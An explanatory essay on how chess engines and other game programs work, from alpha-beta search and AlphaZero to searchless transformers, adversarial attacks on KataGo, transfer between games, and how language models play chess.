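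Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while scoring fewer positions. After finding that A guarantees White 3, the engine scores Black's first reply to B as 2. It can then drop B, because Black's other replies can't raise the score B guarantees White. For C, it has to score two replies before it finds one below 3. In total, it scores six positions instead of nine.

The number of positions alpha-beta can skip grows quickly with depth. If every position has 35 legal moves and the engine looks eight half-moves ahead, there are 35^8 end positions, or about 2.25 trillion. If the engine always examined the best move first, alpha-beta would need to evaluate only about 3 million of them.

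To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the engine needs one good move at each of White's four turns and must check all 35 replies at each of Black's four turns, which gives 35^4, or 1,500,625, end positions. To prove that Black can prevent anything better, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns and must check all 35 moves at each of White's, which gives another 1,500,625. One end position belongs to both sets, so the total is 3,001,249. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than three hours to check all 2.25 trillion end positions, but only about 0.015 seconds to check these 3 million.

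Engines can't always examine the best move first, because finding that move is the purpose of the search. They get fairly close by searching one half-move deep, then two, then three, and using each search to order the moves for the next. They also store the positions they have scored, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Regan estimates that good ordering effectively reduces the 30 to 40 moves in a typical position to about six.

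Modern engines get the effective number of moves per position below two by using risky shortcuts. They search less deeply after moves that looked poor in the previous round of search. They also test strong positions by letting the opponent move twice in a row, and stop examining a line if the opponent still can't recover. With an effective two moves per position, 3 million positions would be enough to search about 21 half-moves ahead instead of eight. But the engine may miss a good move that looked poor at first, and letting the opponent move twice gives misleading results in endings where having to move is a disadvantage.

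Every search also has to stop somewhere. An engine that stopped halfway through an exchange of queens would score one side as a queen ahead, so engines keep following captures and checks until none are left. Regan gives an example in which this isn't enough. White comes out of a series of exchanges with an extra bishop and knight, and an engine that stops there may score White as six or seven pawns ahead. But Black can then make a king move that attacks both pieces and wins one of them, after which the game is a draw.

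### Deep Blue's search and chess knowledge

Deep Blue relied on alpha-beta search, but in slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, its designers described the speed of the chess chips as secondary. They wanted to build in every rule for judging a position that they could find in chess books, and to add rules for every known weakness of computers. They left room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. The machine had 30 general-purpose computers with 16 chess chips each, and every chip had its own move generator, evaluation function and search control.

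IBM also employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time from August 1996 to test Deep Blue and develop its chess knowledge. Gerry Tesauro, who had written a world-class backgammon program, helped tune its evaluation function with his neural network methods. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this function had improved more than anything else since the match Kasparov won. People usually describe Deep Blue as brute force, which leaves out much of this work.

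However, some of what looked like judgment came from search. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue turned down a queen move that would have won material and played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" and suggested that a person might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the machine had spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three. It had found that the queen move would give Kasparov good play in return, while the bishop move would keep the gains without allowing that play. Later in the same game, it allowed a draw that was a few half-moves too deep for it to find.

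### How people choose moves

Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. Demis Hassabis told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 for each decision, according to VentureBeat. A graphic in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of a program that taught itself chess, puts the number in the hundreds. Both figures are estimates, but even if they were ten times too low, Deep Blue could still examine millions of times as many positions as a grandmaster.

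People make up for much of this by recognising patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters placed far more pieces correctly than beginners when the position came from a real game, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks, rather than having unusually good memories for pieces in general. For example, a master sees a castled king with its rook and three pawns as one chunk, while a beginner sees five separate pieces.

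Chunks also help a player choose a move, because a familiar pattern suggests a few sensible ones and the player can ignore the rest. This would help explain why de Groot's masters went straight to the better moves. Regan adds that people tend to calculate a forced series of captures and checks as a single unit.

A player who relies on familiar patterns may never look at a good move that doesn't fit one. People also get tired and upset. Kasparov said that the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, which he lost, left "a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating properly for the rest of the match. Deep Blue had lost the first game, but this had no effect on its play.

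### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero used no human games and no evaluation rules written by people. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe how it learned. DeepMind gave it the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1, which is a prediction of the result. At first both are useless. Training then repeats the following steps:

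1. The program searches from the current position by simulating many lines of play. It favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to high values so far, or that it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages this value into the record of every move that led there.
2. It plays one of the moves, usually one that the search tried often.
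3. It continues in this way for both sides until the game ends, and records the result as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network so that the values come closer to the actual result, and the probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move.
5. It plays the next games with the adjusted network.

The adjustment in step 4 reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

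Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The search tried the possible moves in the proportions π, and the network gave them the probabilities p. The last term stops the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. If the network predicts 0.4 and the player to move goes on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. If the game is a draw, the first term is 0.16. If the network rates two moves as equally likely but the search tries one of them 75 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.69. It falls to 0.56 once the network's probabilities match π.

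Training a network to imitate a search that it guides works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Each improvement in the network then makes the next search stronger.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and finished training after nine. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, and one such processor would have needed more than five years. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of training games at 44 million. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

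### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind then played AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, which had won the leading engine championship in 2016. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, but the match was closer than that suggests because the other 839 games were drawn. AlphaZero scored 574.5 points out of 1,000, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 rating points under the Elo formula. Silver and his colleagues point out that the many draws at this level compress the rating scale.

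In an earlier match, which DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Each program had one minute per move, and critics argued that the conditions put Stockfish at a disadvantage. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, the long time limit in the second match answered the complaint about time.

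AlphaZero ran on four processors designed for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used, so the match does not show which program made better use of the same computing power. But examining more positions was not enough for Stockfish to win. AlphaZero outscored it even with a tenth of its time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

AlphaZero's advantage must therefore have come largely from being better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them. It often gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that its evaluations depended more on context than those of older engines, which used fixed rules. It also arrived at the most popular human openings by itself, so people had apparently discovered something about chess and weren't just following a fashion.

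### Networks that play without searching

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

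The largest network built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on. The ratings of people and bots may not be comparable, because they rarely play each other. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *CHSM8* (2026), which measured several programs against Stockfish, puts DeepMind's searchless networks in a group rated from 2230 to 2580. The claim of grandmaster strength therefore holds only for blitz against people.

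The network also had some help from Stockfish during games. When the network estimated a winning chance above 99 per cent for each of its five best moves, the program checked these estimates against Stockfish's and, if they agreed, played the move Stockfish ranked highest among the five. Without this help, the network could waste a win. In one game, a smaller version could force checkmate in three moves or in five, but both moves had the highest possible score and it chose the slower one. Because it had no memory of its plan, it might then have kept switching plans on later moves. A search would have found the mate and followed it to the end.

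Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how much search adds. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, the "without search" column refers to the version that compares only the positions one legal move ahead.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
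| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | – | 2935 |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440, even though each engine simulated only 400 lines per move. Looking ahead therefore improves play even when an engine already judges positions very well.

A chess network can play well on judgment alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, playing without search, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes a network that recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can keep the opponent out indefinitely, and found the only move that held the draw. Searching a few moves deeper often doesn't help much with a fortress, because nothing changes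 while the defence holds.

The next table compares how many positions each player would examine for one move, with Deep Blue, Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero each searching for three minutes at the speeds quoted above.

| Player | Positions examined for one move |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 36 billion |
| Stockfish 8 | 10.8 billion |
| AlphaZero | 10.8 million |
| Grandmaster | 100 to several hundred |
| DeepMind's transformer | About 30, one for each legal move |

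LeCun's explanation is therefore incomplete. A program that looks at about 30 positions and beats strong players at blitz does not win by examining more positions. Its network might still do something like looking ahead internally, since each layer works on the output of the one before. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or 16 layers solved many more chess puzzles than those with 2 or 4, but that 32 layers brought no further gain. This is consistent with a hidden form of search, but also with a judgment that takes several steps to compute.

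### Stockfish's small neural network

AlphaZero uses a large network and examines relatively few positions. Stockfish uses a much smaller network that is fast enough to search millions of positions. Yu Nasu first developed its design for shogi, or Japanese chess. Because a move usually changes only two squares, the design lets the engine update part of its previous calculation instead of starting again for each position.

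The network in Stockfish, the leading chess engine built around search, originally learned from the scores of an older Stockfish that used rules written by people. For version 19, the Stockfish team trained it on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from Leela, a program in AlphaZero's tradition. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one engine list in April 2026. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 77 per cent against Leela, though the result could depend on the hardware, because the two programs run best on different kinds of processor.

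*Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (VandeVondele, 2026) dates Stockfish 19, the current release, to 5 September 2026. It is rated up to 44 points higher than version 18, which means an expected score of about 56 per cent against it. In tests played as pairs of games, the new version won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. The Stockfish team gave its network new inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some redundant ones for threats. They also removed a second, smaller network that had played badly in some positions.

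### Computing power and better software

If each extra half-move took six times as much computing, Thompson's gain of 200 rating points per half-move is about 77 points per doubling of computing. More recent results allow similar estimates.

| Program | Increase in computing | Gain in rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, around 1980 | 6 times, assumed | 200 | 77 |
| ChessLFM, 2026, with search added | 32 times | 310 | 62 |
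| AlphaZero, against Stockfish 8 | Between 10 and 30 times | 52 | 11 to 16 |

The ChessLFM figures come from *CHSM8*, which compares the network's play with and without its own search. The AlphaZero row is inferred from its match with Stockfish. With equal time, AlphaZero was 52 points ahead. It kept some of this lead with a tenth of the time but fell behind with a thirtieth, so having 10 to 30 times as much time was worth about 52 points. The ratings in the three rows come from different pools, and draws compress those in the last row, so the numbers are only rough. They still fit the shrinking gains that Thompson and Condon found.

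Software has improved enough to outweigh large differences in hardware. In the phone experiment that Regan cites, ten years of software improvements made up for between five and six doublings of hardware speed. The Stockfish team estimates that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality, a gain equal to more than two and a half doublings of hardware speed.

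Stockfish's developers also report that version 16 gained up to 50 points over the version before it, and that versions 17 and 18 gained up to 46 each. If the gains add up, version 19 is up to 186 points stronger than version 15, which gives it an expected score of about 75 per cent against that version. They may not add up, because each figure comes from games between two closely related engines and is the best result the developers obtained.

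Some of the improvement comes from using the same time better. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 16 about 1.5 seconds per position. Its rating was 2711 when it had to spend an equal share of that time on every legal move, and 2935 when it could divide the time as it normally does. Most of the difference probably arose because a normal search spends little time on bad moves.

Software and computing power are hard to separate completely, because developers now use enormous amounts of computing to improve the software. AlphaZero needed thousands of processors to train, and Stockfish's developers ask volunteers to lend computer time for testing. A modern engine can run on a phone partly because other computers have already done the training and testing.

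### Which advantages could exist outside chess

Speed, a reliable memory and freedom from tiredness would help a machine with almost any work it could do. Methods such as searching ahead and learning from results are also useful beyond chess. DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, although it trained a separate network for each game. A network's judgment about chess is much less useful elsewhere. A transformer that takes a chess position as input and can only score chess moves cannot answer a medical question, however well it judges chess positions.

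Deep search depends on knowing exactly what each action will lead to. A chess engine can look 20 half-moves ahead and compute exactly which position those moves produce, even if its score for that position is wrong. If a model of a business or a hospital predicted each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 steps of a sequence right about 82 per cent of the time, and all 60 steps of a longer one only about 55 per cent. Searching further ahead would then partly mean examining events that would never happen.

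Learning as AlphaZero did also requires clear results and practice that can be repeated millions of times. A surgeon can't perform 44 million operations to find out which technique works best, and a government may not know for years whether a policy succeeded, or may never agree on what counts as success. People often have to act on a few examples and incomplete information.

Some fields outside games share features that make chess suitable for machines. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a programmer can run a new program through the same tests thousands of times. A machine could gain a similar advantage in these fields by trying many possibilities, though it would have to learn each subject separately.

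Copying an existing expert program, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish, avoids the need for practice. But they note that this requires a strong source of answers and is unlikely to produce something much better than that source. Most fields have no program whose answers are as good as Stockfish's are in chess.

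## Whether skill at one game carries over to other tasks

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also beat the leading programs at shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi or Go, so AlphaZero is not as much broader than Deep Blue as these wins suggest. Every network started with random settings, so there was no transfer, meaning that training on one game did not improve play at another.

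### One learning method, three networks

Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Silver and colleagues originally developed their method for this game, which suits neural networks well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board. Chess suits them less well, partly because pawns move only forward and a queen can affect the far side of the board. Shogi suits them even less, since players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

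DeepMind used the same network design and settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, adjusting only the amount of random exploration during training, based on how many legal moves each game usually offers. It also had to supply each game's rules and a way of representing its board and moves. AlphaZero overtook Elmo, the champion shogi program, after less than two hours of training, and the fully trained version beat it by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program built only for Go.

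*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This fairly describes the learning method, which worked for three quite different games, but not the network that plays chess, which is as narrow as Stockfish. Someone who takes up shogi after chess already knows what checkmate is and why it helps to attack two pieces at once, whereas AlphaZero had to start again from random moves.

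AlphaZero still needed someone to program the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a successor, MuZero, that learns the effects of moves for itself. Its network has three parts:

1. The first turns what the program sees, such as a board or a video game screen, into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
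2. The second takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes a state and predicts which actions are promising and how the game will turn out.

MuZero looks ahead by applying the second part repeatedly. Its internal states don't have to match real chess positions, as long as they lead to good predictions. It receives a list of the legal moves for the position on the board, but not for the positions it considers while searching.

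MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the best previous program on 42 of them. It outscored human testers on 51, often by a very large margin, but got zero points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the testers averaged 4,753. A player has to do many things correctly in that game before scoring, which probably left MuZero with almost nothing to learn from.

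DeepMind again trained the program separately on each game, so a network that had mastered Ms. Pac-Man had learned nothing about Pong. The main version trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

MuZero's results make the method look more widely useful, because problems outside games often have no exact rules to program. But longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and in Atari they stopped helping beyond about 100 simulated lines. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because MuZero's predictions were less accurate there.

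### Superhuman programs in unfamiliar positions

A trained network may not even be skilled at every part of its own game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version of KataGo to play.

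The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas where the adversary still had stray stones. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

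They then trained another adversary against the corrected version, using about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the original KataGo, and more search makes it less effective but doesn't stop it.

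| Lines KataGo simulated per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 lines per move. Searching 10 million lines takes over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

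The adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points under the Elo formula. But the adversary is not a better Go player than KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. Ratings rank all players in a single order, so they cannot describe three players who each beat one of the others. A very high rating therefore measures how a program does against the opponents it has met, and the program may still have a weakness that none of them looked for.

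Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another Go program, and other people have used the trick against several more. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero. A person who understood the idea could apply it to new opponents more reliably than the program that discovered it.

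From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that simulated 32 lines per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same network, even when KataGo simulated 4,096 lines per move.

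In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They then trained new adversaries against each.

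| Repair | Lines simulated per move | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from chosen positions, until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from chosen positions, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some version of the ring. People find the versions much alike and equally easy to answer, but a network that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next. The repairs did make attacks require more resources. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore a strategy that neither side would choose.

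The results from Wang and colleagues show that a program can be superhuman in the positions that normally arise in a game and still make mistakes an amateur would avoid in other positions of the same game. KataGo's skill therefore seems to cover somewhat less than all of Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their results do not show that Stockfish has a similar weakness.

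### Chess lessons and schoolwork

People often recommend chess lessons because they expect children to become better at mathematics or at thinking in general. The correlation between chess skill and cognitive ability can't show whether lessons have this effect, so researchers have to teach chess to some children and compare them with children who aren't taught it.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 such studies in 2016. Children who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher overall than those who hadn't, with differences of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. The mathematics advantage would move an average pupil to about the 65th percentile of the class, a worthwhile gain if chess had caused it.

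Most of these studies had an inactive control group, whose children carried on with their usual lessons. The chess group got a new activity, a new teacher and extra attention, any of which could raise test scores for a while. Very few of the studies had an active control group, which does something equally new so that researchers can separate the effect of chess from the effect of novelty. In their 2017 review, which also covered music lessons and memory training, Sala and Gobet found that the benefits tended to be smaller in better-designed studies.

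One experiment used draughts as the control activity. Of 233 children aged about eight to ten, some had 25 hours of chess, some played draughts and some did neither. Afterwards the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. Any benefit of chess over draughts, or over playing neither game, was too small for the experiment to detect.

The largest test was a trial of 4,009 pupils in 100 English primary schools, published in 2016 by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity. The researchers chose at random which schools would teach chess, to keep enthusiastic schools or parents from opting in. Pupils aged nine and ten in the chosen schools had about 30 hours of chess lessons during class time over a year. A year after the lessons ended, they scored 0.01 standard deviations higher in national mathematics tests than pupils in the other schools, a negligible difference.

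This trial also had an inactive control group, but that makes the result more convincing, because the novelty of chess lessons could only have helped the chess pupils, and they still did no better. The year's delay before testing is a more serious limitation, since a short-lived benefit could have disappeared by then. Even so, the trial found no lasting improvement, which is what parents and schools mostly hope for.

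These results don't show that people are narrow, since the same pupils were still learning mathematics in their mathematics lessons.

### Language models that train on games

Language models have produced more encouraging results. The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers or moves and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a trading game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker in which each player holds one card. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of a game.

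The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After playing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
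| Qwen3-4B, base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B, base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning-trained | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. For example, a Kuhn poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling always loses two. A model that learns to compare outcomes in this way may do the same in a probability problem. The researchers used another language model to look for such habits in the written reasoning. Late in training, the models split problems into cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions, but they calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games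 and only 28 per cent of the solutions.

The opponent mattered too. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the models worse. A model trained against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but it improved less at reasoning than the model that played itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that particular opponent.

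Self-play also failed without one adjustment to the reward:

adjusted reward = result − average result for that role in that game

If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an average score of 0.4, a win from that side counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and their average score on the question sets fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

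The gains are real, but game skill may not have caused most of them. The base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the two models that had already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. We would expect this if the games mainly taught base models to use abilities they already had, which ordinary training would also have done. Poker alone raised the smallest model to 43.4 per cent, so the other two games together added only about one point. Experiments like this need a comparison group like the draughts group, such as a model given the same amount of training on puzzles unrelated to games.

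Transfer between the games was uneven. Training only on the trading game apparently made the model slightly worse at Kuhn poker. Its win rate against Gemini fell from 21.5 per cent before any training to 16.8 per cent afterwards. A player choosing moves at random won 31.3 per cent.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can also read images. They trained it on the arcade game Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object had turned. The model then improved on mathematics questions with pictures, and its average gain on three sets of these questions was larger than that of a model trained on mathematics. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates, while the rotation puzzle helped most with questions about angles and lengths.

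The games did include some mathematics, however. Xie and colleagues had another model write the instructions for Snake, which included advice such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. The researchers found that these instructions contributed to the gains on mathematics questions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practising the small calculations that the instructions added to the game.

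The model also played seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, which the paper calls "nearly double". But 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man, where points are plentiful. The model scored higher on five games, did as badly as before on Pong and fell from 9 points to 0 on Breakout. Adding up scores from different games has the same problem as adding up skill across domains.

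Chess has been much harder for small language models to learn. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three of them on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, rewarding each move according to its rating by DeepMind's searchless chess network. The models levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5 per cent for a chess program rated 1800. Training on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, made their explanations more thorough but did not improve their puzzle results.

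Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. Before reinforcement learning, none of them could give the position after a sequence of one to five moves. Even the instruction-trained versions picked the better of two moves only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Similar training works well for mathematics, perhaps because models have already read a lot of it. *ChessArena* (2025) describes a training method that supplies some of this missing knowledge before reinforcement learning, through conversations about chess and examples of play.

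This experiment suggests that reasoning ability is of limited use in a subject the model knows little about, but it was not designed to test whether chess improves mathematics. Hwang and colleagues report that another language model reached a rating of 1788 after training on an enormous number of complete games, but they warn that such training can make a model answer ordinary questions with fragments of chess notation.

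### What carries over

In people, game programs and language models, training on one task seems to help with another only to the extent that the two tasks have something in common. AlphaZero's learning method suited three board games because all three have fixed rules and clear results and allow unlimited practice. Comparing outcomes is useful in both poker and mathematics, and coordinates matter in both Snake and geometry. But knowledge of chess positions, which makes up much of a player's or a network's skill, doesn't help on a mathematics test.

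This fits the finding that real problems share some structure, but it gives little support to the old hope that a machine would become generally intelligent by getting good enough at chess. The language models that gained most from games were already fairly general before they played, since they could read, write and do some mathematics. The games let them practise abilities they had learned from text.

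It is still unclear how training on chess itself affects a language model. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on chess, a second on draughts and a third on mathematics for the same length of time, and then give all three new mathematics problems. The model would need to at least keep track of the pieces.

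## How well general-purpose language models play chess

A chess engine stores the board, updates it after every move and considers only legal moves. A language model writes its moves as text, so it can make illegal ones, such as moving a rook that its opponent captured ten moves earlier. Yet the same models write software and prove theorems, so their chess results show how a fairly general system does at a task nobody designed it for.

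### How a text predictor chooses a move

The internet holds millions of chess games recorded as lists of moves. A record that begins "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to the square e4, Black moved a pawn to e5 and White moved a knight to f3. Black very often replies with a knight to c6, so a model that has learned to predict text is likely to write "Nc6". This is a good move, and the model can find it without comparing it with other moves.

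After perhaps a dozen moves by each player, most chess games reach a position that nobody has recorded before, so a language model can no longer rely on memorised openings. To keep predicting sensible moves, it needs some representation of where the pieces are. In a 2024 paper, Adam Karvonen trained a small language model only on game records and found that he could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, even though the training data included no description of the board.

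Most tests of chatbots describe the position in a notation called FEN, which lists the board row by row. Letters stand for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. The row "1k3b2" has one empty square, the black king, three empty squares, a black bishop and two more empty squares. A model has to add 1, 1 and 3 to work out that five squares come before the bishop, which puts it on the sixth. To check whether a rook can move down a column, it has to do similar sums for every row the rook would cross.

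### Illegal moves and lost pieces

ChatGPT's chess in 2022 was a "cascade of elementary blunders and illegal moves", according to The Spectator. Illegal moves were still common in 2025, when *ChessArena* had 13 language models play more than 800 games against each other. It also gave them 1,000 positions and counted how often they chose a legal move. The models saw the board in one version and only the moves so far in the other, called blindfold. The table gives results for models that did not receive a list of legal moves.

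| Model | Legal moves, board shown | Legal moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |

GPT-4.1 is the only model in the table that does not reason at length before answering, and the only one that did no worse blindfold. *ChessArena* found that GPT-4.1 mostly looked at the last move and guessed a plausible reply. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the whole board and made mistakes, particularly in long games. Blindfold chess is hard for people too, but a competent player who can see the board almost never makes an illegal move.

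Even a small rate of illegal moves matters over a whole game. If a model plays a legal move 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 45 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. At 99.7 per cent, the chance is 89 per cent.

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *CHESSQA*, tested what models understand about a position, using 3,500 questions in five categories. The categories roughly follow the order in which people learn chess:

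1. Rules, such as listing a piece's legal moves or giving the position after a series of up to 15 half-moves.
2. Common patterns, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others.
3. The first move of a short puzzle.
4. Judgment, which means choosing the closest of five scores to Stockfish's, from four pawns behind to four pawns ahead.
5. Meaning, which means choosing the one comment out of four that fits the move just played.

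The best of the 15 models, GPT-5, answered 79.3 per cent correctly when it reasoned first and 44.0 per cent when it didn't. It scored 97 per cent on the rules but only 40 per cent on judgment, where guessing would score 20 per cent. In terms of Regan's three parts of an engine, it had nearly mastered the rules, but its evaluation was poor. The models as a group did worst on puzzles, averaging 17.4 per cent.

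Some of GPT-5's wrong answers began with a misreading of the board, such as putting a knight on the wrong square or inventing a piece. Scores improved considerably when the researchers added a list of the pieces and their squares to each question. In other cases, GPT-5 analysed the position correctly but still gave the wrong move.

### Playing against random moves

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested more than 50 models in complete games. On each turn, a model can retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves before it moves. It receives no record of the game so far. A model loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or takes more than ten exchanges to make a move. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

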